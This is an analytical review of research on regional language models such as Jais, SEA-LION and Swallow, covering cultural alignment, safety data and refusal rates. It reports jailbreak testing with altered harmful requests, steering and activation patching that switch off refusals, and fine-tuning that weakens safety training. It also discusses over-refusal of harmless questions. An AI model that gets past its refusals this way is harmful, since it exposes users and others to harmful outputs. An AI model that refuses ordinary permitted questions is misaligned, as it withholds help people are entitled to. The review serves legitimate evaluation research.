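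The researchers looked for a cause inside three models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. They found a feature that was active on 94 per cent of Arabic prompts whichever country was named, but only weak features for individual countries. The prompt's language therefore seems to affect the models more than the country it names. With the observer wording, switching to Arabic cut the variation between countries by 33.5 per cent on average, by 51.9 per cent for Llama and by only 22.6 per cent for ALLaM. Training for Arabic may therefore preserve differences between Arab countries, even where it doesn't bring answers closer to any one of them.

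### Does safety training hide local opinion?

Zahraei and colleagues offer a different explanation for part of the gap between models and people. They argue that a model has often learned local opinion but safety training stops it from answering, an effect they call the alignment veto. They base this argument on 29 questions about topics such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance.

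Even when a model refuses one of these questions, it assigns a probability to each numbered option as its first token. The researchers computed the average answer implied by these probabilities and compared it with the survey. These hidden answers scored 0.718 for agreement, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely. The hidden answers were closer to the survey in 19 of the 23 aligned models.

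They also switched refusal on and off in Llama 3.1 8B by strengthening or weakening one direction in the model's internal activity, which moved the refusal rate from 0 to 100 per cent on 20 test items. In Tulu 3, they copied internal activity from a prompt about a country the model would discuss into a prompt about one it would not, and the model then answered in 42 of 48 cases.

These experiments are good evidence that refusal can block an answer, but weaker evidence that the blocked answer reflects local knowledge. The gap between 0.718 and 0.690 is small and disappears on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, although the full distribution of hidden answers on that set is still slightly closer to the human distribution. The measure is also noisy: reversing the order of the answer options changed Tulu 3's score for a question by 0.147 on average, about five times the gap. The hidden probabilities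 also only weakly indicated which country the prompt had named, so a model might have learned that people across the region tend to be conservative without knowing much about Egyptians or Tunisians specifically.

Human reviewers checked a sample of 500 responses counted as refusals and found that 27.2 per cent contained a real answer, often after a long disclaimer. This doesn't undermine the main result, because the gap grew slightly when the researchers left such cases out.

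The researchers attribute the models' failures to suppression on only 11 of the 29 questions. On nine others, most of them about gender equality, models answered readily but got local opinion wrong, and on the last nine they did well. The first two groups are hard to separate by accuracy. The researchers describe answers on homosexuality and related subjects as reasonably accurate when models give them, but these answers score 0.58, the same as answers on gender equality.

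Alignment as a whole brought models closer to opinion in the region. For OLMo 3 32B, agreement on the sensitive questions rose from 0.477 in the base model to 0.599 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.670 after preference training. Reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged at 0.667 but nearly doubled the refusal rate, from 18.6 to 35.7 per cent. Some of the early gain probably came from learning to answer survey questions properly. This model had no regional alignment data, so if a regional model agrees with local people more than its base model does, the gain did not necessarily come from local examples.

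Local development doesn't prevent suppression either. ALLaM refused sensitive questions more often than harmless ones by 37.6 percentage points, the largest gap of any model. GPT-5 had almost no gap and the highest agreement on the sensitive questions.

### Regional models and people in four Asian countries

National averages from old surveys are a rough standard for a model that gives advice. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, collected new answers from 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Their data set, Re³Culture, includes two standard questionnaires about values and 6,402 responses to realistic questions, such as whether a person should avoid the spotlight. For each question, participants ranked the relevant values and then wrote an answer, once for themselves and once for what they thought their community expected.

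The researchers compared these people with three groups of models. The first two were leading general models and regional models, the latter including a 27-billion-parameter SEA-LION v4.5 and the 20-billion-parameter Swallow model based on gpt-oss. For the third, the researchers fine-tuned 22 country-specific versions of Qwen3.5-27B on six existing sources, from World Values Survey answers to the highly rated responses in CARE, the preference data set described earlier. Each training set was small, with 222 to 2,060 examples.

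In all three groups of models, telling the models to answer as members of the culture generally brought their questionnaire answers closer to those of the human participants. But no group came as close as random subsets of the participants did, even subsets much smaller than the full sample. This comparison somewhat favors the human subsets, because they are drawn from the same sample they are compared against. A new sample of Singaporeans would have been a fairer comparison for SEA-LION.

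The models' answers varied less than people's, even when the prompt described a particular person's age, gender and background. They were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves believed. They also matched adults under 45 better than older adults, and in Singapore they matched Chinese, Malay and Indian residents better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. A model trained on descriptions of a culture might well reproduce that culture's public image in this way.

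Values vary within a country, which makes it hard to give a model "Japanese values". One of the questionnaires scores each person on ten values, such as security, tradition and self-direction, and subtracts the person's average so that the scores show relative priorities. The average difference between demographic groups in the same country was 0.306 points, nearly as large as the 0.354 between countries. Noisier averages from small groups may inflate the within-country figure, but values clearly vary with age, region and ethnicity.

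The questionnaires also poorly predicted what people said about concrete situations. Yao and colleagues used each participant's questionnaire to predict which of two values the same person would put first when answering a realistic question. The predictions were right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People's priorities changed with the subject, with conformity ahead of self-direction in questions about law and rights but well behind it in questions about personal life choices.

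A model could therefore match a population's answers on a values questionnaire and still give advice that those people would reject. The reverse is also possible, so Jais 2's poor scores on survey questions don't prove that Arab users would dislike its advice.

### Why preference labels say little about values

Preference training uses the answers people choose, so it seems like the natural way to teach a model local values. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people give for such choices in PRISM, an existing collection of conversations in which people from many countries rated chatbot answers. They kept only conversations about values or controversial subjects.

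A model classified users' written explanations for their choices in 775 of these conversations. Helpfulness came up in 55.7 per cent of the explanations, factual content in 29.5 per cent, and agreement with the user's values in only 11.4 per cent. That last share was 10.4 per cent for the pairs of answers whose values differed most, so users were not more likely to cite values when the differences were bigger.

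The figures probably understate the influence of values, since people don't always state or even know their reasons and may call an answer helpful because it fits their outlook. Still, a developer who trains on general preference labels from Indonesia can't tell whether the model is learning Indonesian values or just learning to give clear, useful answers. Instructions to annotators can reduce this ambiguity, as in CARE, which asked them about cultural appropriateness. ArabPref's pairs are also less ambiguous, but they concern manners, which are only a small part of what people value.

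The chosen answer also doesn't show why a person chose it. One participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first stressed accurate, verifiable information and the second stressed public safety and social order. A model trained only on their shared conclusion could not learn which reason to apply to another question, such as whether a newspaper should publish a true report that might cause panic.

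Yao and colleagues suggest collecting participants' value rankings along with their answers. A judge model rated 95.3 per cent of the answers as fitting the values participants had ranked. When the researchers swapped the top two values, 84.5 per cent still fitted, so the ranking adds some information but is far from determining the answer. They have not yet trained a model on these rankings to see whether its advice improves.

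### Stereotypes and training in the local language

Most projects use ordinary instruction data in the local language, with little explicit content about values. *Cultural (In)Competence* (Spliethöver, Lötfering et al., 2026) tested whether such data affects a model's knowledge of local attitudes. Models had to judge whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognize a statement as a common stereotype. For example, Americans recognize the claim that Mexicans are lazy as a stereotype, but it is not a familiar one in the Netherlands or China. A model can recognize a stereotype without sharing it, so the task does not measure whether the model holds these attitudes itself.

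The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B on general instructions in English, Dutch or Chinese. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model scores higher for both finding the recognized stereotypes and rejecting the others. Most scores rose, with exceptions such as a slight fall for Mistral in Chinese. Qwen improved from 0.208 to 0.310 on Dutch stereotypes after training on a Dutch version of a small human-written set, and Llama from 0.359 to 0.404 on Chinese ones.

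The results for English make it doubtful that local content caused the gains. Training Llama on 200,000 English conversations raised its score on American stereotypes from 0.272 to 0.401. The same number of Dutch conversations raised its score on Dutch stereotypes only from 0.371 to 0.391. Llama's original training data already contained an enormous amount of American text, so the general English conversations probably added little information about American attitudes.

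Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that further training may have weakened the models' safety training instead. A model trained to avoid offensive material might label almost every statement a stereotype, and all of the models used that label too often. Llama judged American stereotypes better when prompted in Dutch (0.355) than in English (0.272), which can't be because Dutch contains more knowledge of America. The experiment could not separate better cultural understanding from weaker safety training. It also tested each data set only on stereotypes from its own country, so it doesn't show whether Dutch data helps with Dutch stereotypes more than English data would.

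More data did not reliably help. Llama did slightly worse after training on 10,000 or 50,000 Dutch conversations than before training, and slightly worse with 400,000 than with 200,000.

### The developer's country and the prompt's language

If local-language prompts and training change values so little, the original developer's choices may matter more. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) compared two American and two Chinese models on 281 statements from the debate website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". The models agreed or disagreed with each statement, and the researchers converted the answers into scores from −2 to +2 on six dimensions devised by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede.

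The paper concludes that models reflect the values of the country where they were developed, and that prompt language matters less. In its main comparison, American and Chinese models differ in the same directions as Americans and Chinese people. But this comparison uses only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, which exaggerates the contrast. The scores for all relevant statements look quite different. In the table, the American models answered in English and the Chinese models answered in Chinese.

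| Dimension | GPT-4.1 (US) | Llama 3 70B (US) | DeepSeek-R1 (China) | Qwen2.5 72B (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Achievement and fixed gender roles | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
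| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

Individualism is the only one of the six dimensions that separates the two American models from the two Chinese ones, and it does so by only 0.02. On the other five, DeepSeek is closer to Llama than to Qwen. A model's developer seems to matter at least as much as its country of origin.

The finding about prompt language is somewhat stronger. Switching between English and Chinese produced few statistically significant changes, and most of those were in GPT and DeepSeek. However, the Chinese prompts were machine-translated, and no Chinese speaker checked them. Average scores can also stay the same while many individual answers change in opposite directions.

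Negru and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning and later alignment are the main source of the models' values, but they did not test models from before and after those stages. Deliberate choices about data can affect a model's values. Spliethöver and colleagues note that DeepSeek removed text with specifically American views from the training data for an earlier model, which then did worse on tests of American values.

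If companies' choices differ in this way, changing the base model could change the opinions in SEA-LION's answers even when AI Singapore's own data stays the same.

### The missing before-and-after test

None of these studies compares Swallow, Jais or an Indic model with its unadapted counterpart on a survey of values. Re³Culture comes close for Swallow and SEA-LION, but it includes neither gpt-oss-20b nor the chat model that SEA-LION v4.5 was built on. It does include the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, SEA-LION's teacher during distillation. Comparing the two could show whether they share opinions, but not whether SEA-LION got them from Qwen3.5.

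Jinnai compared Qwen3-8B with the Swallow model built on it and found that Swallow agreed much more often with Japanese reference answers about everyday morality. This comparison is the nearest thing to a before-and-after test, and it suggests that adaptation can change moral judgements as well as knowledge. But because the answers were true or false, it could not show whether Swallow reflects the range of opinion in Japan.

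Researchers could run a better test with few resources by asking gpt-oss-20b and Swallow the Re³Culture questions in English and Japanese, with and without an instruction to answer as a Japanese person. Also testing the version of Swallow from before reinforcement learning would show what that stage changed. Isolating the effect of local alignment data would still require a matched-data comparison.

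### Whose values should a regional model carry?

Even with a more accurate test, someone would still have to decide whom the model should match. *Speaking in Code* (Noor and Kanitroj, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, describes language as deeply political in Southeast Asia, where governments have used it both to unite nations and to divide societies. The region has more than 1,200 languages, over 700 of them in Indonesia. A model that supports Indonesian, the national language, can serve the state's idea of the nation while doing little for people who mainly speak another language.

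The state is an obvious candidate to define a model's values because it often pays for the model. The Bangkok declaration refers to a nation's values as if each nation had one set, but a government's values may differ from those of its citizens. Jais 3's safety data covers religion and national leadership, where a disagreement between government and citizens would matter most.

Matching majority opinion also has problems. In the survey data that Zahraei and colleagues used, the average Libyan answer on whether homosexuality is justifiable is 1.1 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always), so nearly everyone chose 1. A model would get an almost perfect agreement score by telling a gay Libyan that homosexuality is never justifiable. Zahraei and colleagues take no position on whether models should reflect local opinion in such cases, but they point out that developers already make this decision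 when they train models to refuse, usually without asking anyone in the region.

Annotators could represent minorities better, but only if the project recruits people from those minorities and accepts their answers. Re³Culture sampled people by age, gender, region and ethnicity, but its reviewers sent back answers written on the community's behalf if the answers reflected only a very small minority's view. That rule is reasonable for describing the mainstream, and participants could still express unusual views in their personal answers. A developer who trained only on the community answers would lose those views.

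Developers' stated aims mostly concern foreign influence. Noor and Kanitroj report that Southeast Asian developers want to serve neglected languages and local needs rather than compete with OpenAI or Google. The developers of MaLLaM, a Malay model, trained it from scratch on 90 billion tokens from Malaysian sources to reduce English-centred bias. Most other teams in the region fine-tune foreign models, and Noor and Kanitroj warn that these models may carry Western assumptions or, in Qwen's case, views acceptable to the Chinese government. AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION from scratch, but 64 per cent of the training text was in English and 13 per cent was in Southeast Asian languages.

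Developers who train a model from scratch on Malaysian text still have to decide which Malaysians it should represent. Noor and Kanitroj found that the region's engineers rarely discuss such questions in depth with experts from other fields. Most of the region's developers release their models openly, so a group that objects to a model can adapt it if it has the money, data and skills, but small language communities often lack all three.

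An assistant can avoid choosing a single set of values by reporting what different people think without adopting any of their views, as in CARE's example about stinky tofu. This is harder on subjects where some users find neutrality itself offensive, and it depends on whether the model can accurately describe the range of local opinion. In tests by Zahraei and colleagues, models came closer to national averages when asked how an average citizen would respond than when asked to play a citizen, but the spread of their answers was less like the real one. A model that reports opinion this way could describe the typical Libyan fairly well but leave out the Libyans who disagree.

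## Safety data and what happens to refusals

A team that adapts a chat model also changes, deliberately or not, which requests it refuses. The original developer has usually trained the model to refuse harmful requests, mostly with English examples. Further training on Thai or Arabic can weaken those refusals, and a regional team may want to add others, such as refusing requests that insult a religion. A model can err by helping with a crime or by refusing a harmless question because it resembles a harmful one (over-refusal).

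### Why adaptation can weaken refusals

Alignment teaches a model to refuse harmful requests by making the opening words of a refusal more probable than those of an answer. But in nearly every example in ordinary instruction data, the assistant provides what the person asks for, so training on that data makes answering more probable in general. *Jais 3* cites Qi and colleagues (2023), who found that even benign fine-tuning can weaken safety alignment.

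An example with invented numbers shows why a team might not notice that training has weakened a model's refusals. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request 95 per cent of the time, which is log-odds of about 3. If training on helpful Thai answers lowers the log-odds of refusal by 3 for every request, the model will refuse this one only about half the time. For a recipe request, the same shift might cut refusals from 0.25 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Tests of language and knowledge would not detect the drop in refusals of harmful requests.

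Refusals learned in English may not carry over to a language the model handles poorly. A team that starts from a base model must teach refusals from scratch, because the model hasn't been trained to refuse.

### The Thai and Nordic versions of Llama

Chae and colleagues tested how easily models released in 2024 could be made to give harmful answers. They wrote ten harmful requests on subjects such as crime, self-harm and discrimination, then tried 75 versions of each, altered to get past refusals.

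| Model | Harmful answers to the ten plain requests | Harmful answers to the 750 altered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 15.6% |
| Typhoon (Thai, from Llama 3 8B) | 1 | 34.0% |
| Nordic model (from Llama 3 8B) | 5 | 70.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0 | 32.3% |
| Exaone 3 7.8B (South Korea) | 1 | 36.5% |
| Ministral 8B (France) | 2 | 73.6% |

The researchers say both adapted models give harmful answers two to three times as often as the original. That fits the Thai model, but by their counts the Nordic model's rate is about 4.5 times Llama's.

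Chae and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for local relevance can make a model easier to misuse unless its developers take care over safety. Their comparison can't show whether local training weakened the refusals Meta had trained. If the Thai and Nordic teams started with Meta's base model rather than its chat model, there were no refusals to weaken, and the teams didn't train their models enough to refuse harmful requests. Chae and colleagues found no documented safety measures for either model, which fits that explanation.

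Weak refusals were also common in models that nobody had adapted. Typhoon did about as well as Qwen2 7B, and Ministral, from a well-known French company, did worse than the Nordic model. Llama was unusually resistant, so adapting it could weaken refusals more than adapting most other models. The 750 requests are variations on only ten. The ones the researchers list are in English, so the rates could be quite different in Thai or Norwegian.

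Since 2024, some regional teams have started publishing their safety data and test scores. Several teams, including the developers of Jais 3 and the latest Swallow models, now also start from a finished assistant, so further training could remove refusals it already has. The Swallow developers say they did no safety tuning on top of gpt-oss, so users depend on whatever remains of OpenAI's refusals.

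### Jais before the third version

For the first Jais chat model, in 2023, the developers collected about 1,000 Arabic examples on religion and politics from websites, partly to teach the model to stay out of certain discussions. Most of the other safety data came from an English collection of about 6,000 risky questions with harmless replies, which the team translated into Arabic.

The chat service also screened each message with two classifiers and a list of banned words. If any of these flagged a message, the user got a standard refusal that the model did not generate. According to the developers, the classifiers' training data included even indirect criticism of a person or group as examples of offensive language, so the classifiers could have blocked a complaint about an official. A system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's message) told the model to refuse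 to write verses from the Qur'an, presumably because a misquoted verse would cause offence.

For Jais 2, the developers moved more of the safety work into training. They gathered 30 public datasets of offensive Arabic and had a model explain, in formal Arabic, why each sentence was or wasn't offensive. They dropped examples where the explanation disagreed with the original label, which left 136,393. They also generated 116,000 questions and answers on risky subjects, about 66,000 of them on regional subjects such as foreign policy, armed conflict and the treatment of minorities. The questions are often accusatory, to train the model to respond calmly to hostile users.

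The regional categories came from a benchmark by Ashraf and colleagues (2025), which the Jais team then used to test the model. The benchmark has about 2,700 general questions, translated from Chinese to English and then to Arabic, and about 3,100 regional questions written by 22 native Arabic speakers. GPT-5 judged whether each answer was safe. It judged answers to regional questions twice, once from the government's point of view and once from the opposition's. The table gives the percentage of safe answers, as reported in *Jais 2*.

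| Model | General | Regional, government view | Regional, opposition view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-adapted 70B (older, built on Llama 2) | 80.63 | 90.47 | 97.71 |
| Jais 2 70B | 82.80 | 88.66 | 93.34 |
| Jais 2 70B with safety system prompt | 88.00 | 99.13 | 99.77 |
| Fanar 9B (Arabic-centred) | 88.15 | 97.35 | 99.29 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.32 | 97.42 | 99.29 |

Without a system prompt, Jais 2 scored lower than its predecessor on the regional questions, and much lower than a general Chinese model. The 66,000 regional pairs therefore gave it no visible advantage, even though their categories came from the test itself. Adding a few lines of instructions as a system prompt improved its score far more than the pairs appeared to.

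The Arabic version of those instructions tells the model to be completely neutral on political and cultural subjects, and to give short, general answers that mention no parties or points of view. The English version has no such rule. Since the benchmark counts a refusal as safe, a model can raise its score by saying less. The effect also depends on who runs the model, because Jais 2 is openly available and anyone who downloads it can leave the prompt out.

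### Five sets for Jais 3

Safety data make up about 0.22 per cent of the tokens in Jais 3's supervised fine-tuning, or roughly 92 million tokens. Their share of examples is larger, at a little over 1 per cent, because most other examples are much longer. According to *Jais 3*, the team concentrated on failures of earlier Jais models and on three subjects it considers sensitive in the region: religion, national leadership and the model's own identity. It chose not to add a large general collection of refusals.

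| Set | Examples | Share of tokens | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 47,500 | 0.07% | Arabic, English |
| Safety data from Jais 2 | 115,800 | 0.10% | Arabic |
| Religious and regional safety | 15,600 | 0.03% | Arabic, English |
| The model's identity | 79,300 | 0.03% | 26 languages, and Arabic in Latin letters |
| National leadership | 600 | Under 0.01% | Arabic, English |

The general set is mostly a public NVIDIA collection. Gemma 4 translated it, and the team kept two thirds in Arabic and one third in English. Native speakers added harmful requests in formal Arabic to cover cases that translation from English would miss. A model generated the safe replies to these requests, so the manner of refusing came from the model. The team set aside 27 of about 5,800 replies because reviewers could not agree on them.

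The religious and regional set is the most carefully designed. It starts from 1,761 prompts about Islam and the United Arab Emirates that an earlier Jais model had answered unsafely or inaccurately. The team generated twelve variants of each prompt. The model should refuse some of these, which are reworded attempts to get the same harmful answer, and answer the others, which are harmless questions on the same subject.

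The harmless variants help keep the model from learning to refuse based on topic alone. If every training example that mentioned a pilgrimage ended in a refusal, the model could reduce its loss by refusing every question about pilgrimages. With both kinds of example in the data, it has to learn to distinguish, say, a request to mock pilgrims from a question about what they should pack.

### Why the team moved to two judges

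At first, a single judge model reviewed the responses in this set and approved 38.9 per cent of them. It flagged more than 10,000 factual errors and about 1,400 responses that complied with a request that should have been refused. The team then changed the rule so that a response entered training only if two judge models from different families approved it.

The reason is the number of bad responses there were to catch. Suppose 12,000 responses are bad and a judge misses one in ten. A single judge lets 1,200 through. If a second judge is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent, only 120 get past both. Using two judges also discards more good responses. If each wrongly rejects a tenth of them, the pair rejects 19 per cent. In practice two models probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

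For its country-knowledge set, the same team used the opposite rule, rejecting an answer only if both models flagged it. The difference makes sense if a wrong answer about religion does more harm than one about a regional dish.

Factual errors outnumbered unsafe responses by about seven to one in the first review. Much of what the project classes as safety work therefore aims to describe Islam and the Emirates accurately. However, two models can give the same wrong answer on a point of Islamic law, and *Jais 3* mentions no scholars among the reviewers of this set.

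### Courtesy, law and political protection

The developers have reasonable grounds for treating some subjects with care. *Jais 2* argues that not every answer a model can give is appropriate, and that answers on politics and religion should be respectful and suit their context. The Jais models serve people in countries that have fought one another, and a chatbot that takes sides in a war could do harm. A public institution also has to obey the law where it operates.

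Some of the written rules behind the Jais 2 data go beyond courtesy and cover political topics. For territorial disputes, they call for balance and peaceful solutions, but also for a fair account of the country's claims and an emphasis on sovereignty. For social inequality, they call for answers that mention relevant government programmes and acknowledge barriers such as history and geography. They allow the views of marginalized groups "if supported by data", but don't set that condition for the government's programmes.

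The scoring guide has a similar slant. One question is whether an answer on regional disputes will "confirm the country's narrative" and affirm its historical claims, which no answer can do for both sides when two Arab states claim the same land. Another is whether the answer avoids criticizing the customs of any group or religion. A doctor's honest account of the dangers of child marriage might fail that test where the practice is customary.

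The Jais team softened one rule. Under the original guide, the judge checked whether the model had refused to answer. The team checked a sample and found that GPT-4o, the judge at the time, had marked many harmless answers as unsafe. Under the new wording, an unbiased, "politically correct" answer that attacks none of the parties also passes. This is a fairer test of a useful assistant, but the team changed the rule while evaluating its own model.

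National leadership is the smallest of the Jais 3 safety sets and the hardest to interpret. It has about 600 factual questions on the leaders of the United Arab Emirates, the project's home country. Accuracy is a good enough reason to include them, since a model can easily confuse members of a ruling family or name a former minister as the current one. But accuracy matters equally for the leaders of Egypt or Morocco, and only the Emirates have a leadership set in the safety data. It is unclear from the published description whether the answers give only facts such as names and dates or also praise the leaders.

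Developers can also handle a sensitive subject by leaving it out of the training data. When the Jais 3 team generated questions from Arab legislation and court rulings, it removed those on sensitive political or sectarian topics. A model trained on the remaining questions might still discuss such laws if asked, but it has had less training on them, which a test of refusals would not detect.

Outsiders could distinguish some of these motives by asking the model the same critical question about the leaders of several countries. If the model is equally cautious about all of them, that would suggest a general rule of courtesy. If it is more cautious about Emirati leaders, that would suggest political protection or fear of legal trouble. Only the developers could say which, and they could help by publishing which rules they adopted to comply with a law.

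### Teaching a model its name

Most of the remaining effort went into how the model identifies itself. Jais 3 inherited a name and a maker from K2 Horizon, and other companies' assistants wrote part of its training data, so without correction it might introduce itself as someone else's product. The team trained it on questions about its name, maker and nature in 26 languages, and removed misleading self-descriptions from the replay data. An existing filter had missed 41 per cent of the cases that a judge model confirmed, mostly because it didn't check reasoning traces.

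Users have a fair interest in knowing which product is answering, and a national model that calls itself ChatGPT would embarrass its sponsors. The objection to identity training is that it changes only what the model says about its origins. Jais 3 can truthfully name its makers without mentioning that Google's and Alibaba's models wrote many of its training examples. Its identity set has 79,300 examples, five times as many as its set on religious and regional safety.

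### Refusal rates in the finished Jais 3 models

The Jais team compared the finished models on 1,254 harmful requests from AraSafe, which native speakers wrote in formal Arabic and several dialects, and 300 in English from HarmBench. The table also includes XSTest, an English test of over-refusal, and the regional questions by Ashraf and colleagues, this time only the controversial ones. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

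| Model | Arabic requests refused | English requests refused | Regional, government view | Regional, opposition view | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 8B | 89.00 | 81.25 | 85.89 | 94.27 | 91.11 |
| Jais 3 7B | 92.42 | 96.00 | 98.67 | 99.47 | 92.89 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 95.37 | 96.00 | 93.21 | 95.87 | 91.78 |
| Jais 2 70B | 88.12 | 71.00 | 83.36 | 88.68 | 92.00 |
| Jais 3 32B | 93.06 | 97.50 | 99.07 | 99.47 | 92.67 |
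| Gemma 4 31B | 92.34 | 86.00 | 97.34 | 99.33 | 92.89 |
| Jais 3 375B | 93.54 | 98.00 | 98.74 | 99.60 | 93.56 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B | 94.18 | 99.75 | 76.56 | 97.74 | 94.67 |

Jais 3 refuses more harmful requests than Jais 2 in both Arabic and English. The improvement is much larger in English, even though most of the safety examples are in Arabic. K2 Horizon's own alignment is a likely reason. *Jais 3* gives no safety scores for K2 Horizon, so these results don't show whether the Arabic training strengthened its refusals, weakened them or had no effect.

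Local data did not put Jais 3 7B ahead on the 1,254 Arabic requests either. Qwen3.5 9B refused about 37 more of them. Some Arabic-centred models refuse less often in English than in Arabic, the reverse of the usual pattern. Fanar 2 27B refused 94.5 per cent of the Arabic requests but only 59.25 per cent of the English ones, so a regional team needs to check refusals in English too.

HarmBench's requests are either direct or attached to a passage of text. A model that refuses these may still answer altered versions. Typhoon gave a harmful answer to one of ten plain requests but to a third of the altered ones. The new scores therefore don't show how Jais 3 would do on the test that Typhoon and the Nordic model failed. Scores also vary a little from run to run, because a minority of prompts get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next.

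The final stage of Jais 3's training, reinforcement learning, included no rewards for safety, and the model would usually have received no reward for refusing a task. This might have made Jais 3 slightly more likely to comply with requests in general. Comparing the released models from before and after that stage would show whether it did.

On the regional questions, Jais 3 has a clear lead over most other models. Every model scored lower from the government's point of view than from the opposition's, which suggests that when models take a side, they more often criticize governments than defend them. The gap is 21 points for Nemotron 3 Ultra, the teacher of SEA-LION-v4.8, and less than one point for the largest Jais 3 model.

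The gap may be small because Jais 3 gives balanced accounts of Arab politics, or because it avoids giving any account. The regional benchmark counts both as safe from either side, so a model that refused every question would score 100 per cent. Jais 3 also learned from the Jais 2 safety data, whose categories came from this benchmark. The team says it kept prompts from AraSafe, HarmBench and XSTest out of the religious and regional set, but it doesn't mention the regional benchmark there.

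### Over-refusal

XSTest is meant to identify models that refuse too much. It mixes 250 harmless prompts with 200 harmful ones that are worded similarly. One harmless prompt is about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The correct response is a full answer to a harmless prompt and a full or partial refusal of a harmful one.

*Jais 3* reports only the combined accuracy, which doesn't show how many errors were refusals of harmless prompts and how many were answers to harmful ones. Jais 3 7B scored 92.89 per cent, so it got 32 of the 450 prompts wrong. If all 32 were harmless, it refused about 13 per cent of the harmless prompts; if all were harmful, it answered 16 per cent of the harmful ones.

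The more serious gap is that XSTest is in English. AraSafe contains safe prompts in Arabic, but the team left them out because it wanted to measure compliance with harmful requests. No published score therefore shows whether the harmless variants in the religious set reduced over-refusal. A Muslim user who asks an ordinary question about divorce or inheritance would notice over-refusal long before noticing that the model refuses to help with a crime. The omission matters more because tests described earlier suggest that refusals can hide what a model has learned about local opinion.

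### SEA-LION and the recognition of unsafe text

AI Singapore's SEA-HELM suite now includes SEA-SafeguardBench, which tests how well a model can judge whether prompts and responses are culturally inappropriate. The scores don't measure refusals, because a model could recognize an unsafe request and still comply with it. As elsewhere in SEA-HELM, a score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing.

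| Safety score | Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B | SEA-LION-v4.8, 30B | Nemotron 3 Super, 120B | SEA-LION-v4.8, 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.20 |
| Filipino | 32.84 | 37.87 | 45.18 | 41.89 |
| Indonesian | 54.40 | 46.07 | 55.19 | 49.32 |
| Malay | 27.32 | 24.58 | 21.35 | 34.73 |
| Tamil | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 65.55 |
| Thai | 56.66 | 45.81 | 30.40 | 32.28 |
| Vietnamese | 40.45 | 48.80 | 47.42 | 47.50 |

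At 120 billion parameters, the average over the seven languages rose by 11.7 points, 9.4 of which came from Tamil. At 30 billion, it fell by about a point. These scores come from the same tables as the cultural scores, so their rows may also be mixed up.

Better Tamil alone can't explain the larger model's rise from 0 to 65.55 on safety. Its score on ordinary Tamil reading tasks also rose, from 17.89 to 80.04, but the smaller SEA-LION model scored 75.26 on those tasks and still scored 0 on safety. The smaller model may have judged the texts badly, or it may have failed to give its verdicts in the form the scoring program expects.

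Indonesian is more worrying, because NVIDIA's models already handled it well and adaptation lowered the safety score at both sizes, by 8.3 and 5.9 points. The larger model's score on Indonesian culture rose by 19 points, but this evidently didn't make it better at spotting text that Indonesians would find inappropriate. AI Singapore lists no separate safety set in the model's training data, although its general instruction collection may include some safety examples. The Filipino safety score fell by 3.3 points in the larger model but rose by 5 in the smaller one, so the training data alone can't explain that loss.
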